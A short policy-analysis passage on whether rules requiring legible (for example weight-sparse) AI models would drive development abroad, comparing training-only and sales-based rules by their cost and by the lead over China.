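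### When the objection holds

The objection that legibility rules would move development elsewhere is strongest against a rule that covers only training, applies in only one country and sets that country's developers back by more than their lead over foreign rivals. Customers could then switch to a better foreign model, and developers would have a reason to train abroad. The objection is also strong if the foreign models are much more dangerous than the ones they replace, since even a modest shift to them could cancel the rule's benefit. The expense alone would defeat a requirement to use weight-sparse models for everything.

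The objection that development would move elsewhere is weak against a rule on sales in a large market if legibility adds only a few per cent to the cost. Developers would lose days or weeks, foreign companies would have to meet the same test, and a separate version might cost more than changing the whole product. For intermediate costs, where a legible design needs perhaps 30% to 150% more compute, the answer depends on which estimate of the lead over China is right and whether other countries adopt similar rules. A government could begin with a requirement that adds little cost and tighten it only as the lead or the number of participating countries grew. It would need to measure the lead regularly, because one strong Chinese release can shorten it by a month or more.
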